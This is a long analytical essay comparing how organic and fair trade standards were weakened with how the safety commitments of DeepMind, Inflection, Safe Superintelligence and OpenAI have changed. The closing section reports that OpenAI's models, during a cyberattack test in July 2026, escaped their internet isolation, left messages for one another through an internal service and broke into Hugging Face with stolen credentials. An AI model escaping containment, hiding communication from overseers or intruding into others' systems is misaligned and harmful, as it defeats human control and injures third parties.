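Hydroponic growers raise plants in water or an inert material and feed them dissolved nutrients. The board advised USDA in 2010 not to certify such operations, but the department never turned the advice into a rule. Food Consumer's *Industry Watchdog* (2016) reported a complaint by Cornucopia that more than a hundred soil-less operations had been certified organic by 2016. The board reconsidered in November 2017 and rejected a ban by eight votes to seven. USDA then announced that hydroponics had always been eligible, and a federal appeals court upheld its position in 2022.

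The two camps disagree about what organic farming is for. A hydroponic tomato can be free of synthetic pesticides and use less water than a field-grown one, which is enough for a shopper who mainly wants to avoid chemicals. Traditional organic farmers think the whole purpose is to build healthy soil, and hydroponic farms grow crops without soil.

Animal welfare has produced a longer fight. On 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump first took office, USDA published a rule requiring more space and outdoor access for organic animals, especially chickens. The new administration delayed the rule three times and withdrew it in March 2018, arguing that the 1990 Act gave the department no authority over animal welfare (USDA 2018). The Organic Trade Association and other groups sued. The Biden administration reversed the legal position and finalised a new version of the rule in November 2023.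 The campaign for tighter wording dates back to the original standards of 2002, according to KCUR's *Organic groups and farmers applaud new USDA organic livestock standard* (2023).

Existing organic poultry farms have until 2029 to meet the rule's requirements for outdoor access and space. Agri-Pulse's *Organic sector pushes USDA to keep animal welfare rule intact* describes how opponents have used the delay to ask for changes. The rule requires a foot of doorway for every 360 birds and limits how tightly farmers can pack birds indoors. The National Chicken Council, which represents chicken companies, wants USDA to drop both requirements because it says they are expensive and would expose flocks to bird flu. USDA was reviewing the rule in spring 2026 and had made no decision.

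This time many large companies defended the stricter standard. In April 2026 Perdue Farms, Danone and Whole Foods signed the Organic Trade Association's letter *Retaining animal welfare as a critical component of the National Organic Standards* (2026), urging USDA to keep the rule. They argued that shoppers pay more for organic meat, milk and eggs because they expect better treatment of animals, and would stop if the label no longer guaranteed it. Aurora Organic Dairy, whose certificate USDA had threatened to revoke nineteen years earlier, also signed.

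The signatories said they were open to adjustments and opposed only a wholesale repeal, so they may not defend every detail. But they had a financial reason to keep the label meaningful, which gave small farmers allies they had lacked in 2005. That support may not be enough: in August 2026 the Vermont farmers' group NOFA-VT saw a "credible risk" that USDA would weaken or overturn the rule before it fully applied (*Write to USDA in Support of the Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards*, 2026).

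### Enforcement and stricter labels

A standard also weakens if nobody checks compliance. Importers and traders once handled organic goods without certification, so a dishonest one could relabel ordinary grain as organic between the farm and the mill. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) closed much of this gap from March 2024 by requiring more traders to be certified and every organic shipment entering the country to have an import certificate. It also strengthened USDA's authority over certifiers. New inspectors now need 50 hours of training before they can work alone.

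The Trump administration then cut staff at USDA and its organic programme, which enforces these rules, by about 30%, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026). The programme's managers said they were working more efficiently, but the institute doubted that they could increase enforcement. The 2003 feed rider had tried to defund enforcement of one requirement, whereas a general staff cut can weaken enforcement of all of them and is much harder to rally shoppers against.

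Some farmers have avoided the federal ceiling by creating their own label. *USDA Rescinds Proposed Organic Animal-Welfare Rules; Small Producers Seek New Label*, a news report from the week of the 2018 withdrawal, described small organic farmers setting up a label because they felt they were competing on unequal terms. The Real Organic Project, which grew out of this discontent and the hydroponics vote, requires farms to hold USDA certification first, grow crops in soil and keep animals on pasture. It can add to the federal requirements because the ceiling binds accredited certifiers, and the project isn't one.

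The project was still accepting applications from farms in 2026, but to use its seal, a shopper has to know what it means and find a shop that sells food carrying it. Organic companies also face competition from vaguer claims such as "regenerative", which has no federal definition. *What's holding organic back?* (Crawford, 2026) lists this competition and doubts about the label's integrity among the obstacles to raising organic sales from about $76 billion to more than $100 billion a year.

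### Fair trade: the same fight without a federal rule

Fair trade certifiers promise that farmers in poor countries receive a minimum price and other benefits. No American law defines the term, so companies bargained with a private organisation instead of USDA. The American certifier, Transfair USA, at first required companies using the label to buy at least 5% of their coffee or other product on fair trade terms. Jaffee and Howard (2016) report in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that Transfair had dropped this requirement by 2000, when Starbucks joined while buying less than 1% of its coffee on those terms.

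Small companies that sold only fair trade coffee accused Starbucks of benefiting from the label's reputation while doing little to earn it. But 1% of a giant company's purchases can be worth more to farmers than everything a small roaster buys. Worldwide fair trade sales grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion by the time of the 2016 paper. Jaffee and Howard accept that a weak standard can do considerable good when it covers a large volume.

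Inflation weakened the fair trade minimum price for coffee. Fair trade organisations set it at $1.26 a pound in 1988 and did not link it to the cost of living. They raised it several times, but by 2014 it was worth 96 cents in 1988 money. It would have had to be $2.70 to keep its original value.

Nearly all the small, committed companies had left Transfair by 2011. That year it renamed itself Fair Trade USA and left the international system so that it could certify plantations growing coffee and other crops previously reserved for small farmers. Shoppers soon had four rival labels to choose from. Some were stricter than Fair Trade USA, including one created by a Latin American association of small farmers, although scholars usually expect new labels to undercut old ones. The farmers could create their own label because nobody had legal control of the words "fair trade". But that freedom also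 left most shoppers unable to tell the labels apart, and the groups behind the strictest labels have the least money to explain them.

### Four lessons from food

Jaffee and Howard compared the two cases in the hope of learning how a movement can best respond when companies weaken its standards. The speed of market growth, the size of the participants, the design of the governing bodies and the movement's response all seem to have mattered in these histories.

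A movement that grows fast has little time to settle its rules before large companies arrive. California's organic farmers began certifying one another in 1973, and by the time the federal label appeared almost thirty years later, many shoppers had firm ideas of what organic meant. Transfair, by contrast, gave up its 5% rule within a few years of starting.

A large participant can bargain for exceptions because its departure would hurt everyone else. Starbucks could offer Transfair more coffee sales than many small roasters combined. USDA may have faced similar pressure with Aurora, since revoking its certificate would have removed a major supplier of organic milk from the market.

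The design of the governing body determines who can object, and when. USDA had to publish its 1997 draft and accept comments, which gave opponents time to organise. At Transfair, by contrast, the chief executive had considerable power and outside groups had no meaningful part in decisions. But an open process helps only with decisions that go through it, and Congress bypassed USDA's process by attaching both organic riders to spending bills.

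The movement's response may matter most, because it often reversed the weakening of the standard. Protest defeated the 1997 draft and the feed rider, and lawsuits helped revive the animal welfare rule. These successful campaigns mostly concerned things an ordinary shopper could understand immediately, such as sewage sludge on lettuce, and some also had the support of companies that were paying to meet the standard. The 2005 rider, the new voting rule and the certification of hydroponics survived, and these changes were more technical or had strong industry backing.

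Organic food and fair trade are famous partly because people fought for them. Sociologists would be less likely to study a standard that a company quietly weakened without opposition, so these cases probably make pressure seem to work more often than it does.

### What this suggests about AI developers

People concerned about AI have already studied standards in other industries. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later an Anthropic employee, offered to pay for case studies, and researchers produced several dozen. His own short study of animal welfare labels suggested that the first draft of a standard is especially important, because people who revise it try to keep the companies already taking part. The history of the organic label supports this only partly. The phrase "access to pasture" stayed in the standard for years after its weakness became obvious,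 but the 1997 draft shows that the public can get a bad first version thrown out if people see the text in time.

If AI safety rules follow the same course, companies will argue about definitions, exceptions, deadlines and enforcement budgets, and will seldom ask to abolish the rules. A promise of "appropriate" outside testing is vague, like "access to pasture", while a promise to give named testers thirty days with the finished model is specific, like the 120-day grazing rule. But fixed numbers can become outdated, as the fair trade price shows. A test that was demanding for one generation of models may be easy to pass, or irrelevant, two generations later.

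The safety practices that an outsider can check should last longest. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework or run the tests it listed, but it is much harder to tell whether its managers took a worrying result seriously.

Large developers may come to defend rules they once resisted, if they have paid to comply and fear that a rival will not. They may also prefer a single federal rule that bars states from requiring more, and Congress has been debating whether to limit state AI rules in this way.

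AI starts in a worse position than organic food did on speed, size and governance. The industry has grown much faster, a few enormous companies dominate it, and each company writes and amends its own safety framework without having to accept public comments. Much therefore depends on the fourth factor, which is how employees, researchers, journalists and voters respond.

AI differs from organic food in several ways, most of which make the outlook for AI worse. AI has no certified safety label that shoppers recognise, and there is no clear evidence that consumers pay more for a safer model. Businesses may pay for one that is reliable or keeps their data secure. But a precaution against a catastrophe protects everyone, including people who bought from a careless rival, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Perdue and Danone defended the animal welfare rule because their organic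 sales depended on it, whereas an AI developer that defends a costly safeguard may have no such income to protect.

In the food cases, small idealists mostly faced large companies that arrived later, whereas a safety-focused AI developer may become the largest company in its industry. That would give it more power to set an example, but it would also have more to lose from its own rules and could benefit from laws that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The small dairy farmers who objected to Aurora's settlement had a direct commercial interest in strict enforcement, and the AI industry may have no comparable group of strict competitors.

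Partial success is also worth less in AI. Each organic field keeps some pesticide off the land, whatever the next farm does, whereas one careless AI developer could cause a disaster that harms everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If four of them reduce their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1.4%, even though the fifth has changed nothing. But if the fifth takes advantage of their caution by rushing ahead, and its risk rises to 4%, the total goes back up to about 4.4%.

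## DeepMind, Inflection and Safe Superintelligence: bought, hired away or kept apart

Small developers have obtained the outside money they need in different ways. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google and tried to protect its safety aims through the conditions of the sale. Inflection raised money from investors, but Microsoft hired most of its staff two years after it started. Safe Superintelligence, which is funded by investors and sells nothing, has stayed independent so far.

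### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had long thought that advanced AI might threaten human survival, and one early investor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, shared his concern. Google bought the company in January 2014, after Facebook had also shown interest. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

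Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the terms. Reports at the time said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. A year later, Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the terms also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, described a further document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The magazine reported that the ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built, meaning a system that can do most of what a human mind can do.

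Google never named the board's members or announced a board decision. Journalists' histories of the company describe a single meeting, which Elon Musk, another early DeepMind investor, hosted at SpaceX in 2015. By the end of that year Musk had helped start OpenAI, partly because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind. The board's main power depended on an invention that DeepMind had not yet made, so Google could accept the condition in 2014 without giving up anything it then wanted to do.

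DeepMind did once accept oversight that outsiders could see. In 2016 its new health division, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about kidney injuries, appointed a panel of independent reviewers who could hire their own experts and publish their findings. The panel issued reports in 2017 and 2018. DeepMind also promised never to connect patients' data to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and the panel closed. Google could end the reviewers' authority by moving the division they oversaw.

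The founders also spent years trying to loosen Google's control over the whole laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. A review body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

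DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent the laboratory. If the founders had resigned, they would have had to leave the computers and the code behind.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its in-house AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis became head of the combined Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models used in Google's chatbot and many of its other products. The merger made the bar on military use hard to apply. Once DeepMind's researchers were building Gemini alongside Google's other researchers, and Google was selling it to businesses and governments, it was no longer clear which technology was DeepMind's and therefore covered by the bar.

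A separate pledge covered all of Google. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law, but these commitments are much more open to interpretation than the exclusions were.

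Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on systems that support national security. He may sincerely have changed his mind as states came to compete over AI, though some of his staff had not. *TIME* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. Google now sells AI to the US military.

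The conditions therefore lasted about as long as they required little sacrifice from Google. No outsider could enforce them, because the only parties to the agreement were Google and a company it owned.

### What DeepMind changed at Google

DeepMind's people gained considerable power inside Google. Hassabis runs its main AI laboratory, and Legg is the laboratory's chief AGI scientist. In this they resemble the Tennessee Valley farm interests, which were strong enough to change the agency that took them in. In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, an unusual warning for senior managers at a company of Google's size to give about their own product.

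Their laboratory also produced safety research that other companies took up. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write in code. In one experiment a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one in each pair. A program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot was then trained to move in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

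OpenAI later used a descendant of this method to train ChatGPT, and most large developers now use something similar. It spread easily because it also makes a model more pleasant and useful, so companies give nothing up by adopting it. Some safety researchers think it did as much to speed up the industry as to make it safer, since it turned awkward text predictors into products people would pay for.

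A later paper came closer to a call for restraint. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which a group led by DeepMind's Toby Shevlane published in May 2023, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use them. Such tests are now central to frontier safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. But the paper's co-authors came from many institutions, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much of the idea was DeepMind's.

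DeepMind's staff took ideas to other AI developers as well as to Google. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control superintelligent systems, and then moved to Anthropic in 2024. This is the professional route by which DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike, and it would have operated even if DeepMind had stayed independent.

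Google would probably have done some safety research without buying DeepMind. Researchers at Google Brain helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's founding papers. The purchase seems to have expanded safety research at Google and given it more senior standing, but it didn't give safety researchers dependable power over products. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a first safety report on the model.

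### How Microsoft emptied Inflection without buying it

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. They made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The company designed its chatbot, Pi, to be kind and supportive, and Suleyman spoke often about the need to contain powerful AI.

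Inflection was soon a recognised voice on safety. In July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release. It had just raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of $4 billion. But Pi had only about a million daily users and earned very little, while each new generation of models cost more to train.

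In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, and also hired Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees. It agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, according to press reports. Most of that was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and the rest was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

Such a deal works because an AI start-up has few assets apart from its staff, models and access to computers. Employees can resign, and California, where Inflection had its offices, does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. A licence lets the new employer legally use the models they built. The fee goes to the start-up, which can pass it on to investors who might otherwise object. Inflection's investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. Microsoft bought no shares, so it avoided the advance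 review that American competition law requires for large acquisitions.

Britain's competition authority ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal to hire Inflection's team, with its know-how, and license its technology amounted to a merger. It cleared the merger because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The authority assessed only the effect on competition, and no regulator was responsible for examining what would happen to Inflection's safety promises.

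Those promises stayed with Inflection, because a corporate charter binds a company's directors but not employees who leave. A new chief executive, Sean White, turned the company towards software for businesses and said later in 2024 that it had stopped competing to build the most advanced models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, Inflection and fifteen other companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that studies such policies, listed twelve companies that had published one by late 2025. Inflection, which by then had little use for one, was not among them.

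Microsoft had made the same promises as Inflection at the White House and in Seoul, and it published its framework in February 2025, so no written commitment disappeared from the frontier. But the industry lost a separate company whose directors had a legal duty to consider the public. The people who had made Inflection's promises now worked for a company without that duty.

Suleyman may have brought some of his caution to Microsoft. In November 2025 he announced a team there to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control, and he has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape that control. If Microsoft halts a valuable project for that reason, it will suggest that hiring him changed the company. His promise has not yet been tested, and he made promises at Inflection too.

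### Safe Superintelligence: one product and no customers

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They planned to build a single product, a safe AI system more intelligent than people, and to release nothing before it. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for work such as removing abusive posts.

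SSI's founders called their plan a "straight shot". A company without customers to keep doesn't have to match each rival's launch and can take as long as its research needs, but it still has to pay for that research. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a profile of SSI by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that investors put in $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion.

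Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, but Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left to join Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, and Sutskever replaced him. Meta had hired away a founder, as Microsoft did at Inflection, but the rest of SSI's team stayed. SSI has since discouraged its employees from advertising where they work, to make it harder for recruiters to find them.

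Sutskever has become less sure of the straight shot. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him on 25 November 2025 whether it was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the "rat race", but he said research might take longer than he had hoped. He had also come to think that the public needs to see powerful AI to understand it, because even an interesting essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with watching an AI do it.

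Patel also objected to the original plan because engineers had made aircraft and Linux safer largely by putting them into use, noticing failures and fixing them. He could not think of a technology that had become safe mainly because people thought hard about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He compared the system he envisions to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. On this view, SSI could not finish making its product safe in private, because the product would keep learning after release.

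This may or may not be dilution. Darnhofer and colleagues distinguish a farm that becomes more professional from one that gives up a principle, but that distinction depends on motive. SSI might release a model early so that people can prepare for what is coming, or because its backers want revenue, and the launch would look much the same from outside. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that a company without a product is safe because investors can't judge its sales.

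That protection may be weakening. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an Israeli newspaper report from August, said some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though it named no source. One investor, Gavin Baker, had said that SSI would launch its first model within days, but the launch did not happen.

SSI has also become more dependent on a supplier. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it was investing in SSI and giving the laboratory access to Nvidia's newest systems. Together, these would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Verdict, a business news site, cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors.

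Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. Rivals raise more money, he argued, but spend much of it on serving customers and building product features, so the gap in research is smaller than it looks. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever conceded in the same interview that building the very best system takes much more computing power than testing an idea. The Nvidia deal fits that distinction. SSI posted that day, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," which *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) identifies as the important part of the announcement.

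By autumn 2026 SSI had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people, but it had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch gave it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year, and a 42% chance of still having shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's guesses about a very secretive company.

### Whom can a silent laboratory influence?

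SSI has not published a safety framework, a test result or a method for keeping a system under control, so other companies cannot copy its practices and it fails the first of the five tests for now. The third test is hard to apply because nobody outside SSI can check whether it still follows the safety practices it began with.

SSI has influenced investors by showing that well-known researchers can raise billions without a product. Other scientists have since left large laboratories to found expensive start-ups, and FutureSearch calls SSI the purest example of these "neolabs". But SSI's promise to release nothing until its system is safe has not spread with the funding model. A rival making the same promise would need investors willing to wait for years, and few founders have Sutskever's reputation.

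There is a reasonable safety argument for keeping research secret, because a paper that explains how to make models learn faster would help every developer, including careless ones. The argument is much weaker for discoveries about how to control models. Patel asked Sutskever why it is so hard to teach a model what people want, and how to make models learn as robustly as humans do. Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. If SSI has a better way to make AI reliable, the companies whose models the public already uses cannot adopt it while it stays secret.

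Competition therefore affects SSI even though it has no customers, because rivals give the laboratory a reason to guard its ideas. But Nvidia says it invested after "rare access" to SSI's research, and the two companies will also work together on Nvidia's future computing systems. That work could let SSI influence hardware that the whole industry buys, but neither company has said that it involves safety.

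SSI could still matter a great deal if it succeeds. A system that was more capable and easier to control would give every rival a commercial reason to learn how it was made, and SSI could publish or license its safety methods. But Sutskever told Patel that people will change their behaviour as AI becomes more powerful, and that they have to be shown such AI because they can't imagine it. SSI's competitors are the companies showing it to them now, so his reasoning counts against the straight shot as a way to change the industry until SSI succeeds.

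## OpenAI: from nonprofit counterweight to commercial leader

SSI was Sutskever's second attempt to keep a laboratory away from commercial pressure. The first was OpenAI, which he started in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several others. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would have no shareholders to satisfy. Musk gave it $38 million during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

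### The promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter stating that its main duty was to humanity. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

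OpenAI could have lost its whole business by keeping this promise, far more than Google risked when it agreed to an ethics board for DeepMind. But OpenAI would also decide when the promise applied, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. If a rival claimed a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could answer that the true figure was 40%, or that the rival cared too little about safety.

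In the same charter, OpenAI made the case for growth. It wrote that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it had to work at the cutting edge of AI, and that it expected to need "substantial resources".

OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), although the charter was still on its website in June. Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping one project to win would be a mistake, however careful its staff were. The view also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company sells AI to the public.

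### The capped-profit company and the first split

Musk left the board in February 2018, after the other founders refused to give him control of OpenAI or merge it with Tesla. That December he emailed them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. It said it would have to spend billions on computers and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving its mission. So it capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft, an investor since 2019 (Fortune, 2026), put in $1 billion that July and supplied the computing power.

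OpenAI also presented the cap as a safety measure. In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, it wrote that without a cap it might chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But a cap reduces the incentive to chase profit only when a company is close to reaching it. Until then, its investors want growth as much as any other shareholders do.

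Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic the following year. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary, treats their departure as an early sign of the conflict between safety and commercial pressure. Amodei, however, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that neither the Microsoft deal nor commercialisation as such had driven him out. He said that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to build AI carefully, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

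Whatever the reason for the departures, OpenAI lost many of the people most likely to oppose rushing, and it now faced a new competitor. OpenAI had expressed concern about this kind of race in its charter.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors, including Sutskever and the policy researcher Helen Toner, removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

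Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. It already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran the company's computers, so the staff could have resumed their work there fairly quickly. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

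OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not stop employees from resigning, and the threat that staff would leave for Microsoft was enough to get him reinstated. Four months later, Microsoft did hire away most of Inflection's staff.

People still disagree about how far safety caused the dispute. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the dispute came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Both accounts can be true, because a board that doubts what its chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

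Press reports at the time said that the directors also asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. Nobody has shown that the directors had the charter's promise in mind, but this was probably the closest OpenAI has come to combining with a safety-conscious rival.

### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the attempt to remove Altman, OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups, and its board formed a safety and security committee.

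Interconnects argues that OpenAI could have given safety a fifth of its computing power for most of its existence, but not once competition and investment had grown so much. The wording of the promise counts against this explanation, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 three years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total. Chips were scarce in the first year, which may explain a delay, but a company expecting to grow tenfold could have caught up later.

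OpenAI also changed the mission statement that it, like other American nonprofits, includes in its yearly tax filings. It used to write that it wanted AI to benefit humanity safely, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings and found that the one for 2024 cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure. The shorter statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI does, but it leaves critics with fewer stated commitments to hold the company to.

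### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Inflection had used. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Some investors had set deadlines for the change. A $40 billion funding round in March 2025 would have shrunk to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

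State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it was registered, and California, where it operated. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Former employees and other charities objected. In May 2025, after talks with both states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

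Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, let the conversion go ahead in October 2025. She wanted to prevent the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission, according to the text of her announcement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Her conditions, and those in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), gave the nonprofit several powers:

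- It appoints and removes the directors of the new company.
- Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a product.
- Within a year, at least two of its own directors must have no seat on the company's board.

When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.

OpenAI removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held 27% and other investors and employees held the remaining 47%. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

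Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly describes OpenAI as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The rule about separate directors shows why critics worry, because the board is largely supervising itself if all but two of the nonprofit's directors also run the company.

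Even so, the conditions improve on DeepMind's private agreement with Google, because OpenAI made its promises to public officials who can investigate it.

Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in May 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

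### Money, weak governance or personal choice

Interconnects argues that the need for money changed OpenAI. A developer that wants something like $100 billion for its next models has to either look normal to traditional investors or belong to a company that already has the money. Its priorities then move towards those of big technology companies, even if its culture stays the same.

The actions of people who fell out with Altman support this reading. Musk also thought OpenAI needed billions, and proposed attaching it to Tesla. Amodei left to build AI more carefully, and Anthropic then took billions from Amazon and Google. Sutskever is now raising billions for SSI. These people held very different views but all sought billions, so Altman can hardly have invented the need for the money.

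The need for capital explains the details less well. OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control in 2024, supposedly to attract investors. When two attorneys general refused to allow it, the investors stayed. They were evidently willing to accept a restriction that OpenAI had been ready to drop, so the nonprofit might have kept more power if someone had insisted on it. The superalignment team's computing power would also have become cheaper to provide each year.

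Individual choices mattered most in November 2023. The directors acted without preparing the staff or Microsoft, and then did not explain themselves. If they had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept some employees on their side. But because OpenAI had taken outside money, Microsoft already had a licence to its technology and supplied its computers, and the staff had shares to protect, so any board would have found it hard to win.

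Capital therefore probably determined OpenAI's direction, while weak governance let it go further than investors required. Only the attorneys general, who had the power to refuse permission, got back something that OpenAI had planned to give up.

### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI had been loosening its restraints, but in 2026 it twice stopped training its most capable models. Commercial pressure therefore does not fully explain its behavior.

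The first pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's models. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned down and the models cut off from the internet. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software components, which they also used to leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

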